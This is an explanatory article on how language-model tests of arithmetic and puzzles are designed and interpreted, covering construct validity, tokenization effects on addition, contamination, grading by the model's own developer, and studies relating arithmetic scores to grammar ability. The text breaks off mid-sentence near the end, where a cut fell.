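# Testing language models with unfamiliar material and independent checks, and why arithmetic and puzzle scores can mislead

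## What a test of a language model measures

A language model is a computer program that predicts text. Given the beginning of a passage, it calculates how likely each possible next piece of text is, and by adding one piece at a time it can write an essay, answer a question or produce working code. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. Developers do not write a model's abilities into it by hand, so even they have to test it to find out what it can do.

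In many tests of language models, the model adds long numbers, completes patterns in a grid or plays a board game. These are *non-linguistic tests*, meaning that their difficulty lies outside language, even when the tester poses them in text. People still often read the scores as measures of language ability or general intelligence. Whether that reading is sound depends on how the model works, what else the task requires, and who marked the answers.

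### How a model reads, writes and learns

A language model reads and writes text in *tokens*, which may be whole words, fragments of words or short groups of digits. In *Language Models as Models of Language*, Millière (2024) gives the example of "linguistics", which GPT-3, a model OpenAI released in 2020, receives as "ling", "u" and "istics". A linguist would divide the word differently. In the OpenAI models that *Tokenization counts* (2024) examined, a number of seven to nine digits is likewise split into three tokens.

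In the first stage of training, a language model gets a stretch of text and predicts the next word, at first no better than chance. A training program compares the prediction with the actual next word and adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the error smaller if the same context comes up again. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this stage pre-training and its product a base model. The text comes from many sources. *K2-Horizon* (2026), for example, describes a family of open models trained on web pages, code, mathematics, scientific literature and material in many languages, including about 10 trillion synthetic tokens.

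In the second stage, post-training, developers refine the base model for particular uses. They may train it further on examples of the answers they want (supervised fine-tuning), or use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and a reward signal favours the good ones. The reward can come from human preferences or, for mathematics and code, from an automatic check that the answer is right. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) describes an additional "midtraining" stage that leading models now go through between these two.

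A tester needs to know whether a model is a base model or has had further training. A base model continues text, so it may respond to an exam question with another exam question. Supervised fine-tuning changes this behaviour, but according to *Controllable AI* (2026) it mostly elicits and formats capabilities that the base model already has. A fine-tuned model can therefore score far above its base model without knowing much more. If a model has been post-trained on mathematics, a high arithmetic score may reflect only practice in arithmetic.

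### From an ability to a claim

A *benchmark* is a set of tasks and a rule for scoring the answers. Testers can use it to compare models. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks conducted with a team of 29 experts, describes each as a chain in which testers choose an ability to measure, pick a task to stand in for it, score the model on the task, and use the score to make a claim about the ability. For example, GSM8K, a widely used collection of school mathematics problems, is meant to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning. The model answers short word problems, and an answer scores only if it matches the key exactly. The score gives stronger support to the modest claim that the model solves school word problems than to the larger claim that it reasons logically.

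A language model can score zero on an addition question for reasons other than poor arithmetic. Suppose the question is "What is forty-seven plus thirty-eight?" and the answer key contains "85". A model that replies "75" scores zero. It may have added seven and eight correctly but dropped the carried ten, which is a failure of arithmetic. Or it may have misread "thirty-eight" as "twenty-eight" and correctly added forty-seven and twenty-eight to get 75, which is a failure of language. Another model that replies "eighty-five" also scores zero if the scoring program compares the reply with the key character by character, although only the answer format is wrong.

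The tester needs a few more trials to tell these cases apart, because the score alone is not enough. The tester can write the same sum in digits, ask the model to rewrite the two numbers in digits without adding them, and accept a correct answer in either spelling. Such checks have found problems before. *Language Model Behavior* (2023), a survey of earlier models, reports that some stopped replying with numbers as the sums grew larger, and that slightly rewording a mathematical problem could change the answer even when the solution stayed the same.

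*Construct validity* is the degree to which a test score is evidence about the ability that the tester wants to measure. A score on arithmetic word problems, for example, is good evidence of skill at those problems and much weaker evidence of command of English. The idea comes from psychological testing, where researchers needed to assess traits, such as personality, that nobody can observe directly. Benchmark designers have applied it unevenly. Bean and colleagues found that 78% of the articles they reviewed defined the ability in question, but almost half of those definitions were contested, and only 53% of the articles offered any evidence of construct validity. In 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a call for comments on draft guidance, that consistent practices for valid and reproducible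 evaluation are "only beginning to emerge".

A *task demand* is anything a test requires besides the ability it is meant to measure. Millière points out, for instance, that to say whether a sentence is grammatical, a model needs to know what "grammatical" means as well as the grammar itself. Tokens can add a demand that a human examiner would never notice. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, includes a test of restoring common English words from their reversed spelling. GPT-3 succeeded on fewer than one word in 200, even with examples in the prompt. Yet human readers could tell its short news articles from real ones only 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A tester who had only the spelling score could have concluded that GPT-3 knew hardly any English.

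Designers can sometimes remove a demand that a test isn't meant to measure. GSM8K requires reading, reasoning and calculation, and its designers gave their model a calculator so that arithmetic errors would not be mistaken for reasoning errors. Bean and colleagues suggest going further by letting the model answer with a mathematical expression, which the scoring program evaluates. When a demand can't be removed, they advise testing it separately. About a fifth of the benchmarks in their review require answers in a structured format such as JSON, and a model may have the right answer but get the format wrong.

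### Familiar material and the choice of examiner

A score also depends on how closely the test resembles the model's training data. Test material is *in-distribution* if it is like that data and *out-of-distribution* if it differs in some stated respect, such as the length of the numbers. *Limitations of Language Models in Arithmetic and Symbolic Induction* (2022) reports that a model called DeBERTa, trained to add numbers of one to five digits, got nearly all such sums right but none of those with longer numbers. A report that gave only the first result would lead most readers to believe that the model could add.

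*Contamination* is a narrower term, meaning that the test items themselves, or close copies, are in the training data. GPT-3's developers, for example, searched its training data for 2,000 addition problems from their own test and found 17. An item can be new to the model and still in-distribution, as a fresh five-digit sum would have been for DeBERTa. An uncontaminated test therefore rules out recall of those particular items, but it doesn't show how far the ability extends beyond familiar kinds of problem.

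*Self-evaluation* is when a model's answers are graded by the model itself, a related model or the organisation that built it. For example, a developer might have its chatbot grade the chatbot's own essays and publish the average. Testers use models as graders because a program that compares characters cannot recognise "eighty-five" and "85" as the same answer, and language models are the best automatic tools for that job. About 17% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used a model as judge for at least part of the scoring. This is not self-evaluation if the judge comes from an unrelated developer, so readers of a score need to know whether it does.

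*Independent validation* is confirmation of a result by a party that did not build the model and has no stake in the outcome. For example, the trade publication PYMNTS reported in *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* (2026) that NIST would evaluate models on data withheld from them beforehand, starting with models that handle both images and text.

### GPT-2 and "Three plus five equals"

Bender and Koller (2020) argued in *Climbing towards NLU* that a system trained only on the form of language, the visible marks or audible sounds, cannot learn its meaning. They defined meaning as the relation between an expression and what a speaker intends to communicate with it, and they held that this intent concerns something outside language. They defined a language model as any system trained only to predict strings of text.

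Their best-known illustration is an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two English speakers. It learns to predict their messages and eventually impersonates one of them, but it has never encountered the things the words refer to. A vague compliment is enough of a reply when the other speaker describes a home-made coconut catapult, but the octopus can't give her useful advice when she is running from a bear and needs to know what to do with a couple of sticks.

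In an appendix, Bender and Koller turned to arithmetic, which they treated as a small world outside language that a system has to map words onto. They gave GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, the opening "Three plus five equals" and printed five continuations. None gave the correct answer, eight; four gave seven, six, ten and five, and the other continued with dialogue and gave no number. The one that gave seven went on to a scene with characters from the film *Frozen*, and the one that gave five went on to a dispute about the Catholic Church. Bender and Koller judged the problem "beyond the current capability of GPT-2, and, we would argue, any pure LM".

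The chain from ability to claim is very long here. The ability is connecting words to something beyond them, the task is continuing a sentence, the score is zero out of five, and the claim covers every system that learns only by predicting text. Five samples from one model could not establish that claim. Bender and Koller based it on a theoretical argument and used GPT-2 as an illustration. Still, the appendix contained a prediction that anyone could check.

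In the essay *To Dissect an Octopus* (2020), Julian Michael argued that GPT-2 could continue "Three plus five equals" with a wrong number without lacking the ability to add. GPT-2 was trained to produce plausible web text, and a web page containing those words may well be a story in which a character gets the sum wrong. Michael therefore called asking for the correct total "out-of-task". On this view, even a perfect copy of a human mind, if its job were to predict web text, would fail a test that scored its predictions for truth. The objection is a good one, but it leaves open whether GPT-2 could add.

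The prediction about sums turned out to be wrong. GPT-3, which appeared the same year, got every two-digit addition right when its prompt included worked examples. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) tested four base models that were closer to the "pure" model in the prediction, since they had no instruction tuning or fine-tuning for arithmetic. They scored between 98.5% and 100% on simple addition. These models have 7 billion or more parameters, compared with 774 million for the GPT-2 in the appendix, but Bender and Koller had set no limit on size.

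It is simpler to say that the prediction was wrong than to exempt these models because their training data gave them some access to meaning. Bender and Koller did concede that a collection of program code contains tests that pair inputs with outputs, and that a learner equipped to interpret those tests would have partial access to meaning. Written sums with their answers could count as the same kind of help. But GPT-2 learned from web text too, and if a few sums in the training data are enough to disqualify a model, the prediction covers hardly any existing model. The larger thesis about meaning is a separate question, because neither correct totals nor GPT-2's wrong ones show whether a model can connect words with the world.

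The sections below follow the order in which someone designing or judging a test usually meets these problems. They start with the ability being tested and whether an arithmetic score bears on language at all. They then cover the other demands of a task, first in addition problems and then in puzzles and grids, where the format can make a model fail even if it is capable of the reasoning. Next come how to test language directly, how to check that the material is new, and how to work out why a model does worse on altered problems. The last sections cover what goes wrong when models or their developers grade themselves, how an outside party can confirm a result, and how much a confirmed result establishes.

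## Deciding whether an arithmetic score says anything about language

A high score on adding long numbers shows that a model can add. To treat it as evidence about language too, a tester has to name a specific language ability and give a reason to think it goes together with arithmetic. Arithmetic is quite relevant to explaining an electricity bill to a customer, for example, but has little to do with choosing the right form of a verb.

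### Naming the ability

Bean and colleagues made eight recommendations to benchmark designers, and the first is to define the ability before choosing a task. They found that nearly half of the existing definitions are contested, but this finding involves some judgement. When two reviewers coded the same 46 articles, their agreement averaged 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so another team might well classify different definitions as contested.

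Where experts disagree about a term, Bean and colleagues suggest stating what it excludes, for example that repeating a memorised answer does not count as reasoning. Where an ability has several parts, as it did in 61% of the benchmarks, they suggest measuring each part separately. GSM8K, a collection of school word problems, gives a single score, although its designers attribute the difficulty to a combination of reading comprehension and logical reasoning. A high score is evidence of both, at least at the level these problems require, because a model that misreads a question will usually get the answer wrong. A low score could come from a weakness in either.

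Bean and colleagues propose that annotators rate how much reading and how much reasoning each problem demands. A bare sum such as "47 + 38 =" would rate close to zero for reading. A score on bare sums therefore can't stand in for a score on word problems, even though people call both arithmetic.

The other recommendations apply once designers have named the ability they want to test. They should keep unrelated demands out of the task, choose items that represent the ability's whole range, acknowledge the weaknesses of reused material, plan for contamination, report statistical uncertainty, study the errors and explain why the score measures the ability. Only 16% of the benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Bean and colleagues illustrate the need for representative items with AIME, a mathematics exam taken without calculators. Its problems use numbers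 that are easy to handle on paper, so a model's score does not predict how well it will handle larger ones. Since a mathematics score can fail to predict performance on other arithmetic, testers should not assume that it predicts performance on grammar.

Studying a model's errors is particularly useful for judging a claim about language. A score on word problems is some evidence of how well the model reads if most of its wrong answers come from misreading the problems, but hardly any evidence if most come from mistakes in carrying digits.

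### The dispute over GPT-3's sums

In 2020, readers of the forum LessWrong argued about what GPT-3's arithmetic scores meant. The model's developers had tested it with *few-shot* prompts, which put solved examples in front of the question and leave the model's parameters unchanged. For arithmetic they used 50 examples, and they also tried one example and none. The paper that introduced GPT-3 gives these scores for addition:

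| Digits in each number | No examples | One example | 50 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 76.9% | 99.6% | 100% |
| 3 | 34.2% | 65.5% | 80.4% |
| 4 | 4.0% | 14.0% | 25.5% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 3.5% | 9.3% |

Nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous blogger who had used GPT-2 extensively, questioned the results in *GPT-3: a disappointing paper* (2020). Nostalgebraist accepted the developers' conclusion, based on a search of the training data, that GPT-3 was working the sums out rather than looking them up in a memorised table. But GPT-3 might have learned ordinary arithmetic from text, in which case the examples only showed that the prompt called for sums. Alternatively, it might have had a general ability to pick up formal systems (sets of symbols with fixed rules) and worked out from the examples what "plus" meant. That ability would not be linguistic at all, and Nostalgebraist thought it "would be remarkable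 to find in a language model".

Fifty correct sums cannot show which of these two explanations is right, because both predict the same answer to the next sum. Nostalgebraist asked what a model could learn from the fiftieth example that it had not learned from the first 49. The example might rule out a strange system in which "52" means 37 and every other numeral has its usual meaning, but someone who already knows how to add doesn't need to rule that out.

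The columns with fewer examples are more informative. A model that relies on examples to find the rules can't find them when it is given none, yet GPT-3 got 77% of two-digit sums right with no examples. One example, such as 48 plus 76 equals 124, fits countless operations besides addition, but it raised the two-digit score almost to 100% and produced about two-thirds of the total gain on three-digit sums. GPT-3 must have learned most of what it knows about addition in training. The other 49 examples raised the three-digit score by a further 15 points. Rule-finding may have contributed to that gain, or the examples may just have made the model more consistent in treating the text as a list of correct sums.

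To find out, Nostalgebraist proposed testing GPT-3 on "fake arithmetics", invented systems that look like arithmetic but follow other rules. If the model had a general ability to learn formal systems, it should score far above chance on these, and not much below its scores on real arithmetic. Its scores should also depend more on how simple the rules are than on how closely they resemble ordinary addition. A commenter who liked the idea added that the prompt would have to make clear that the operation was made up. One could introduce a new symbol, "@", give examples such as 3@7=8 and 4@4=3, and then ask for 2@7. Researchers have since run many experiments on arithmetic with altered rules, which a later section covers.

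Several commenters thought the existing scores already settled the question. One pointed to the jump in scores between prompts with no examples and prompts with 50. The model's parameters did not change, so the improvement had to happen while it was reading the prompt. The commenter took this as proof that GPT-3 could detect and continue arbitrary patterns. It isn't proof, because examples can also help a model by showing it which of its existing skills to use. Julian Michael's objection to the "Three plus five equals" test was similar: a prompt may fail to call for a skill the model has.

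Another argument was that general reasoning is the simplest explanation, because it would account for GPT-3's sums, its answers to analogy questions from a college entrance exam and its correct use of invented words. Nostalgebraist replied that analogies and invented words are tasks in English, so success on them is no evidence of an ability to learn systems unrelated to English. The reply is sound, but it relies heavily on the distinction between linguistic and non-linguistic reasoning, which one commenter doubted was important.

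A third commenter rejected it outright and held that language, mathematics and abstract reasoning lie on a single continuum and differ only in complexity. On this view, an arithmetic score measures the same ability as a language score, but at a higher level of complexity. The claim is worth taking seriously because researchers can test it. If it is true, models should acquire abilities in order of complexity, and a change that improves a model's mathematics should not worsen its language.

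One objection to the fake-arithmetic test is that many people would also fail to work out a new operation from a handful of examples, which is why IQ tests include questions of this type. A model's failure would therefore not show that it lacked general reasoning, unless many people lack it too. A success would still be strong evidence of general reasoning, however well people do on average.

One commenter suggested giving a few hundred sums to a model of GPT-3's size that had never seen any language. If it learned to add, the skill would not depend on language. A pocket calculator already shows that a machine can add without English. It is still unclear whether skill at sums and skill with language occur together often enough, in systems that learn from text, for one to be evidence of the other.

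### Formal and functional competence

That question is easier to answer if we divide language ability more finely. Mahowald and colleagues (2024) distinguish *formal linguistic competence*, command of a language's rules and patterns, from *functional linguistic competence*, the use of language to do things in the world. According to Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, formal competence covers the permissible sounds and parts of words, word order, subject-verb agreement, and the meanings of individual words. Functional competence draws on formal reasoning (including mathematics and logic), knowledge of the world, keeping track of a situation as a text unfolds, and understanding other people.

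The sentence "The keys on the cabinet is worth three pounds each, so all four cost eleven pounds" contains a formal mistake, "is" for "are", and a functional one, "eleven" for "twelve". A speaker could make either mistake without the other. On this scheme, a bare sum tests one of the four ingredients of functional competence and no part of formal competence. A word problem tests the same ingredient but also requires enough formal competence to read the question.

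The scheme comes from brain research. In the work that Hanna and colleagues summarise, a set of brain regions called the language network responds to sentences, heard or read, but not to mathematics, music or computer code. Some neuroscientists think this research relies too heavily on one kind of brain scan, and others reject the separation of formal from functional language altogether. Even if the division holds for people, it may not hold for a language model, which learns grammar and arithmetic from the same text by the same procedure, so the evidence has to come from the models themselves.

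### When models acquire grammar and arithmetic

Some developers publish checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at intervals during training. Researchers can test each checkpoint to see whether two abilities appear at the same point in training.

Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier (2026), in *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations*, tracked a range of abilities through the training of OLMo-2 7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They wanted to find the ability that makes a model's internal activity match the left half of the human brain better than the right. They used ten checkpoints, the first after 1 billion tokens of text and the last after about 4 trillion. The grammar tests presented pairs of sentences, one acceptable and one not, and counted how often the model gave the acceptable one the higher probability. The arithmetic test had the same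 form, with pairs such as 36 × 41 = 1476 and 36 × 41 = 1486.

The grammar scores rose sharply at around 10 billion tokens, a quarter of one per cent of the way through training. The model began to write well-formed prose between 5 and 13 billion tokens. Scores on GSM8K, the arithmetic test, rose later, as did scores on school science questions and tests of common sense. Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier repeated the tests that use pairs on two models from another family, Pythia, and again the arithmetic curve did not follow the grammar curve.

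The difference in test format weakens the comparison between grammar and GSM8K. In the grammar test, a model only has to prefer the correct one of two sentences, and it will be right half the time by luck, whereas GSM8K requires the exact answer to a problem with several steps. The harder format could make the GSM8K score rise later even if the underlying abilities developed together. The arithmetic pairs are better evidence because they have the same format as the grammar pairs and the same 50% chance of a correct guess.

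One result goes against the idea that models learn language first and everything else afterwards. Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier also tested whether the model could tell correctly nested strings of brackets from incorrect ones, another non-linguistic task. The model learned this well before it learned grammar. They suggest that it may have picked up the pattern from the earlier part of each string, or that the faulty strings contained giveaways, such as an opening curly bracket directly followed by a closing round one. Whatever the reason, the model learned the bracket task before grammar and the word problems after it, so "non-linguistic" covers abilities that a model acquires at different times. A score on one non-linguistic test may therefore not even be a good guide to another.

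*Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn, 2026) reports a still wider gap between grammar and a test of social understanding. In a false-belief test, a character puts an object in one place, someone else moves it while the character is away, and the question is where the character will look. OLMo 2 scored above 80% on a grammar benchmark after 0.05% of its training. It did not beat chance on false beliefs until 12.5%, 250 times as far into training, although the paper's text puts the ratio at 25. The grammar score then stayed steady, while the false-belief score went up and down.

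The late rise in the false-belief score doesn't show very precisely when social understanding appears, because the score depends on wording. By the end of the main training stage, the 13-billion-parameter version answered 94% of false-belief questions correctly when they included the word "thinks", as in "John thinks the book is in the…". With the same wording, it answered only 19% correctly when the character had watched the object being moved and so had a true belief. Kouwenhoven and colleagues conclude that the word "thinks" pushes the model towards the answer that contradicts the facts. A tester who asked only the false-belief questions would have greatly overestimated the model's social understanding.

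These studies imply that a finished model has almost certainly learned basic English grammar. It will do well on a simple grammar test whether its arithmetic is good or bad, so a reader can learn almost nothing about its grammar from its arithmetic score. GPT-3, for example, wrote convincing news articles but got more than 90% of five-digit sums wrong.

### Whether the same machinery does both

Abilities that appear at different times could still rely on the same parts of a model. Hanna and colleagues studied five base models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. For each of ten tasks, they searched for a *circuit*, the smallest set of internal connections that can do the task more or less alone. Five tasks were formal, such as making a verb agree with its subject, and five were functional, such as naming a country's capital or completing "The war lasted from the year 1842 to the year 18" with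 a later year.

The method works by interference. For verb agreement, the researchers give the model "The keys on the cabinet" and record how strongly it prefers "are" to "is". They then run it on "The key on the cabinet", which calls for "is", and save the internal activity. Finally they run the first phrase again but replace the activity everywhere outside the proposed circuit with the saved activity from the second. If the model still prefers "are", the circuit is doing the work. They measure how well it does so, its faithfulness, as

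F = (m_C − m_0) / (m − m_0)

where m is the performance of the whole model, m_0 is its performance when all the activity comes from the altered phrase, and m_C is its performance when only the circuit runs normally. A value of 1 means that the circuit accounts for everything the model does on the task, and 0 means that it accounts for nothing. Hanna and colleagues took the smallest circuit that reached 0.85. The circuit for verb agreement contained on average 0.7% of a model's connections.

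They compared the circuits in two ways. The first was overlap, the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number found in at least one of them. The median overlap was 0.11 between a formal and a functional task, and 0.15 between two formal tasks. So grammar and reasoning mostly use different connections, but so do different points of grammar. They found no sign of a single language region like the one neuroscientists describe in the brain.

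The second comparison ran one task's circuit on another task, and this time the formal and functional tasks did separate. A formal circuit recovered a median of 11% of the model's performance on a different formal task, and a functional circuit recovered 14% on a different functional task. When circuits from one group were run on tasks from the other, the medians were 1% and 5%. All these figures are low, but when the researchers grouped the tasks by which circuits could perform them, the formal tasks formed their own cluster. The separation was clearer when they repeated the analysis with whole components and with single neurons instead of connections.

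Hanna and colleagues measured overlap for bare arithmetic, such as "25 + 3 =", in one model, Llama-3 8B. They also tested a second task without any language, repeating a random token. The overlap of these two tasks with the formal ones averaged 0.09. The arithmetic circuit also had little in common with the circuit for choosing a later year, even though both tasks are about numbers. This counts against treating a sum as a sample of either language or "reasoning". But the result comes from one fairly small model, and two tasks with low overlap could still share something important, since a few shared connections might matter more than many others.

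### Why scores on different tests rise together

Arithmetic scores could be informative about language even if models use different mechanisms for the two. Models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. If this pattern is reliable, a tester can predict a language score from an arithmetic score, much as a doctor can estimate a child's vocabulary from the child's height without supposing that height improves vocabulary.

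*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) compared the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks. The average correlation between two tasks was 0.56, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Burnell and colleagues used *factor analysis*, a statistical technique from intelligence research that looks for a few underlying abilities, or factors, that could explain many scores. Three factors accounted for 82% of the variation, and they named them comprehension, language modelling and reasoning.

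GSM8K depended almost entirely on the reasoning factor, with a weight of 0.96 on reasoning and 0.02 on language modelling. BLiMP, a grammar benchmark, showed the reverse, with 0.80 on language modelling and −0.09 on reasoning. The reasoning and language-modelling factors had a correlation of only 0.22, with an uncertainty range that included zero. Reasoning had a correlation of 0.51 with comprehension, which covers tasks such as summarising an article or answering questions about a passage. So in this sample a mathematics score was some guide to a model's comprehension but a poor guide to its grammar, roughly as one would expect from the distinction between formal and functional competence.

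Burnell and colleagues also found that models with instruction tuning, extra training in following instructions, scored higher on the reasoning factor and lower on the language-modelling factor. This is hard to reconcile with a single scale on which mathematics is further along than language. The lower language-modelling scores don't show that instruction tuning damages a model's English, because most of those tasks measure how well a model predicts the next token of ordinary text, and developers who tune a model to answer questions are no longer training it for that. The study covered only 29 models, a small sample for factor analysis, and they date from 2020 to 2023. The three-factor description also fitted the data poorly by the usual standards.

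A larger analysis gives more support to the view that arithmetic scores are informative about language. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) describes how Ilić and Gignac (2024) took 3,862 models from a public leaderboard, removed redundant ones and analysed the remaining 591. The average correlation between tests was 0.73. Ilić and Gignac found one general factor behind every test, plus a smaller one that combined reading and writing with specialised knowledge. They had expected separate factors for reasoning, quantitative knowledge, reading and writing, and specialised knowledge, as in a well-known theory of human intelligence, but could not get that structure to fit. The general factor explained about 66% of the variation in scores, and they compared it to the general factor that many psychologists see in human intelligence tests.

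The average weight of a test on the general factor was 0.81. Two tests with that weight would correlate at about 0.66 (0.81 × 0.81) even if they had nothing else in common. This is the best evidence available for reading an arithmetic score as a sign of general ability.

It is also the kind of result that differences in size could produce on their own. Larger models tend to do better at nearly everything, so if a sample contains both small and large ones, almost any two scores will rise together. The eight models in this table are invented:

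| Model | Parameters | Arithmetic | Grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 billion | 20% | 60% |
| B | 1 billion | 20% | 70% |
| C | 1 billion | 30% | 60% |
| D | 1 billion | 30% | 70% |
| E | 70 billion | 70% | 80% |
| F | 70 billion | 70% | 90% |
| G | 70 billion | 80% | 80% |
| H | 70 billion | 80% | 90% |

Across all eight models, the correlation between arithmetic and grammar scores is 0.88. Among the four small models it is zero, because those that score 20% on arithmetic average 65% on grammar, and so do those that score 30%. It is also zero among the four large models, which average 85% on grammar at either level of arithmetic. Someone who did not know the models' sizes could usually guess from the arithmetic score whether a model was good at grammar, but only because the score is a clue to size. The arithmetic score would add no information about grammar for someone who already knew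 that a model had 70 billion parameters.

### Separating size from ability

Kearns tried to find out how much of the correlation between real tests is of this type. The data were the scores of 4,395 models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection that includes logic problems, questions about dates and the detection of sarcasm. For each task, Kearns fitted a curve that predicts a model's score from its size alone:

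score = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(log n − b)))

Here n is the number of parameters and c is the score expected from guessing, such as 0.5 when there are two options. The value of b sets how large a model must be to do well, and a sets how steeply the score rises. The resulting curve is S-shaped, starting at chance and levelling off near 100%. Kearns subtracted the predicted score from each model's actual score to find how much better or worse the model did than others of its size. In the invented table, the same step would leave differences of 5 points up or down, with no correlation between the two tests.

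In the real data, accounting for model size lowered the average correlation from 0.64 to 0.48, so size explained part of the relationship. But models that scored better than expected for their size on one task still tended to do so on others. Size also mattered much more for some tasks than for others, explaining 52% of the variation on a task about humorous changes to names and 12% on a puzzle about who is telling the truth.

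The remaining 0.48 is evidence for the informative view, but a general ability is only one possible cause. Parameter count doesn't capture how much text a model trained on or how good that text was, and either could raise many scores at once. All 19 tasks were multiple choice, so skill with that format could also raise many scores. The sample is also less varied than its size suggests. Kearns excluded only models with missing results, whereas Ilić and Gignac had cut a similar list from the same leaderboard by more than four-fifths to remove redundancy. Kearns also left out BIG-Bench Hard's arithmetic task because the leaderboard did not report it for every model, so the figure describes how scores on reasoning puzzles and language questions are related in general, rather than the link between arithmetic and grammar.

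Correcting for size can also remove too much. If larger models score better because they have more of some general ability, then removing the effect of size removes part of that ability too. Kearns addressed this with a fuller statistical model, in which size influences underlying abilities and those abilities influence the scores. Ordinary factor analysis of the same data had produced one dominant factor that explained 72% of the variation the tasks share. In the fuller model, two factors of similar importance replaced it, at 41% and 36%, and Kearns concluded that the dominant factor had mostly reflected size.

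A result in the thesis weakens this conclusion. Kearns also fitted a version with S-shaped curves but no allowance for size, and it gave almost the same split, 41% and 37%. The S-shaped curves therefore seem to have broken up the dominant factor, with little contribution from the allowance for size. Allowing for size did give a more economical description of the data. The fuller model predicted scores on a task not used to fit it with a smaller average error than the main rival method, but the difference could easily have been due to chance.

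Kearns's thesis also explains what a tester should look for in correlations of this sort. Two mathematics tests should correlate with each other, which psychologists call *convergent validity*. That correlation should also be stronger than the correlation between either test and a test of something else, such as geography, which is *discriminant validity*. If a mathematics test correlates just as strongly with a geography quiz as with another mathematics test, it may be measuring only how good the model is in general. A high correlation between arithmetic and language scores therefore makes it easier to predict one from the other, but harder to argue that either test measures the ability it is named after.

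### When training on mathematics improves other abilities

Correlations don't show whether improving a model's mathematics would also improve its language. If a developer trained a model only to improve its mathematics and it also got better at language tasks, that would be more direct evidence of a connection.

Developers have put much effort into this kind of training, partly because mathematical answers are easy to check. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) examined more than 20 open models that scored highly on recent mathematics benchmarks. It tested them on other kinds of reasoning, including science questions, programming, planning and logical deduction, and on tasks that need little reasoning, such as conversational question answering and following instructions. To compare the models, it introduced a "Transferability Index", which measures how far a model's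 gains in one area carry over to another.

Some of the models that improved at mathematics also improved in other areas, and some did not. The wider gains count against the view that mathematical ability is separate from a model's other abilities. They also fit the finding that reasoning and comprehension scores tend to rise together, since conversation and following instructions both draw on functional competence. But all of these models had high mathematics scores, so a buyer who saw only those scores could not have told which models had also become better at conversation.

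## What an addition problem demands besides addition

Even when a tester only wants to know whether a model can add, a long sum comes with two additional task demands. The model has to work out which digits belong in the same column, and it often has to write the first digit of the answer before it has added the last column. People with pencil and paper hardly notice either demand.

### One sum as a model meets it

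To add 1234567 and 89012 on paper, a child writes the shorter number under the longer one with the units lined up. A language model gets the problem as a single row of tokens. Its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, may group digits in threes from the left, which turns 1234567 into 123, 456 and 7, and 89012 into 890 and 12. No token in one number then covers the same columns as a token in the other. For example, 456 covers the thousands, hundreds and tens, while 890 covers the ten-thousands, thousands and hundreds.

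Grouping digits from the right, as people do with commas, gives 1, 234 and 567 for the first number and 89 and 012 for the second. The columns now match, and the model could add group by group: 567 + 012 = 579, 234 + 89 = 323, and the 1 stays as it is. With left-hand grouping the model can still add correctly, but it must first work out the place of every digit. The value of the 4 in 456 depends on how many digits come after that token, and the model has to learn from its training data that the token contains a 4.

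Developers have split numbers into tokens in different ways. According to *Tokenization counts*, GPT-3's tokenizer had single tokens for some three-digit numbers but not others, so two four-digit numbers could split in different places. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 group digits in threes from the left, and the first two generations of Meta's Llama models use one token per digit. Using one token per digit avoids uneven groups, but a 60-digit number then becomes 60 tokens, and to add two such numbers the model has to match the 37th digit of one with the 37th digit of the other.

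Writing order causes a separate difficulty. School addition starts with the units and carries leftwards, but a model that gives only the answer writes the leftmost digit first. For example, 44444 + 55555 is 99999, but 44445 + 55555 is 100000. Changing one units digit changes every digit of the answer, so the model has to account for the units column to get even the first digit right.

### Early experiments with number formats

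Nogueira, Jiang and Lin (2021), in *Investigating the Limitations of Transformers with Simple Arithmetic Tasks*, trained Google's T5 model to add numbers written in different notations. With ordinary notation, it failed to learn five-digit addition. When they labelled each digit with its place, so that 32 became "3 10e1 2", it learned to add numbers of up to 60 digits. The operation was the same, but the model no longer had to work out which column each digit belonged to.

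*Tokenization counts* showed that digit grouping also mattered in models already in use. It tested the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 90 sums of seven- to nine-digit numbers, with eight solved examples in each prompt. GPT-3.5 got 75.6% right with plain digits and 97.8% with commas, which force the tokenizer to group digits from the right. GPT-4's accuracy rose from 84.4% to 98.9%.

The commas most likely helped because they changed the direction of grouping. Commas are also common in written numbers, but spaces, full stops, dollar signs and hash signs in the same positions worked about as well, and few people write 8#302#080. Commas also add tokens, which gives the model more computation before it answers, but separators that kept the left-hand grouping added just as many tokens without producing the gain.

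GPT-3.5's errors also fit this explanation. With plain digits, it got only 8.25% of sums right when the answer was longer than both of the numbers added. In 8302080 + 3529456 = 11831536, for example, the two seven-digit numbers split at the same places, but the eight-digit answer splits one column to the left. When the answer was no longer than the numbers, plain digits did about as well as commas. The number of carries made no visible difference. Having the model repeat the numbers with their digits grouped from the right before adding them also recovered the lost accuracy, so the 75.6% score understated how well GPT-3.5 could add.

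### Sums of up to 100 digits

In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test on later models. They generated 100 random sums at each length from 1 to 100 digits, with both numbers the same length, and gave each model all 10,000 with the prompt "What is A + B? Write just the answer." They ignored commas and accepted a reply if any number in it was correct, so the answer format can't explain much of the failure.

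Every model became much less accurate as the numbers grew, except Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution, which could run short programs. Most models already made a noticeable number of errors at 20 digits. Bie and colleagues then looked for two kinds of mistake:

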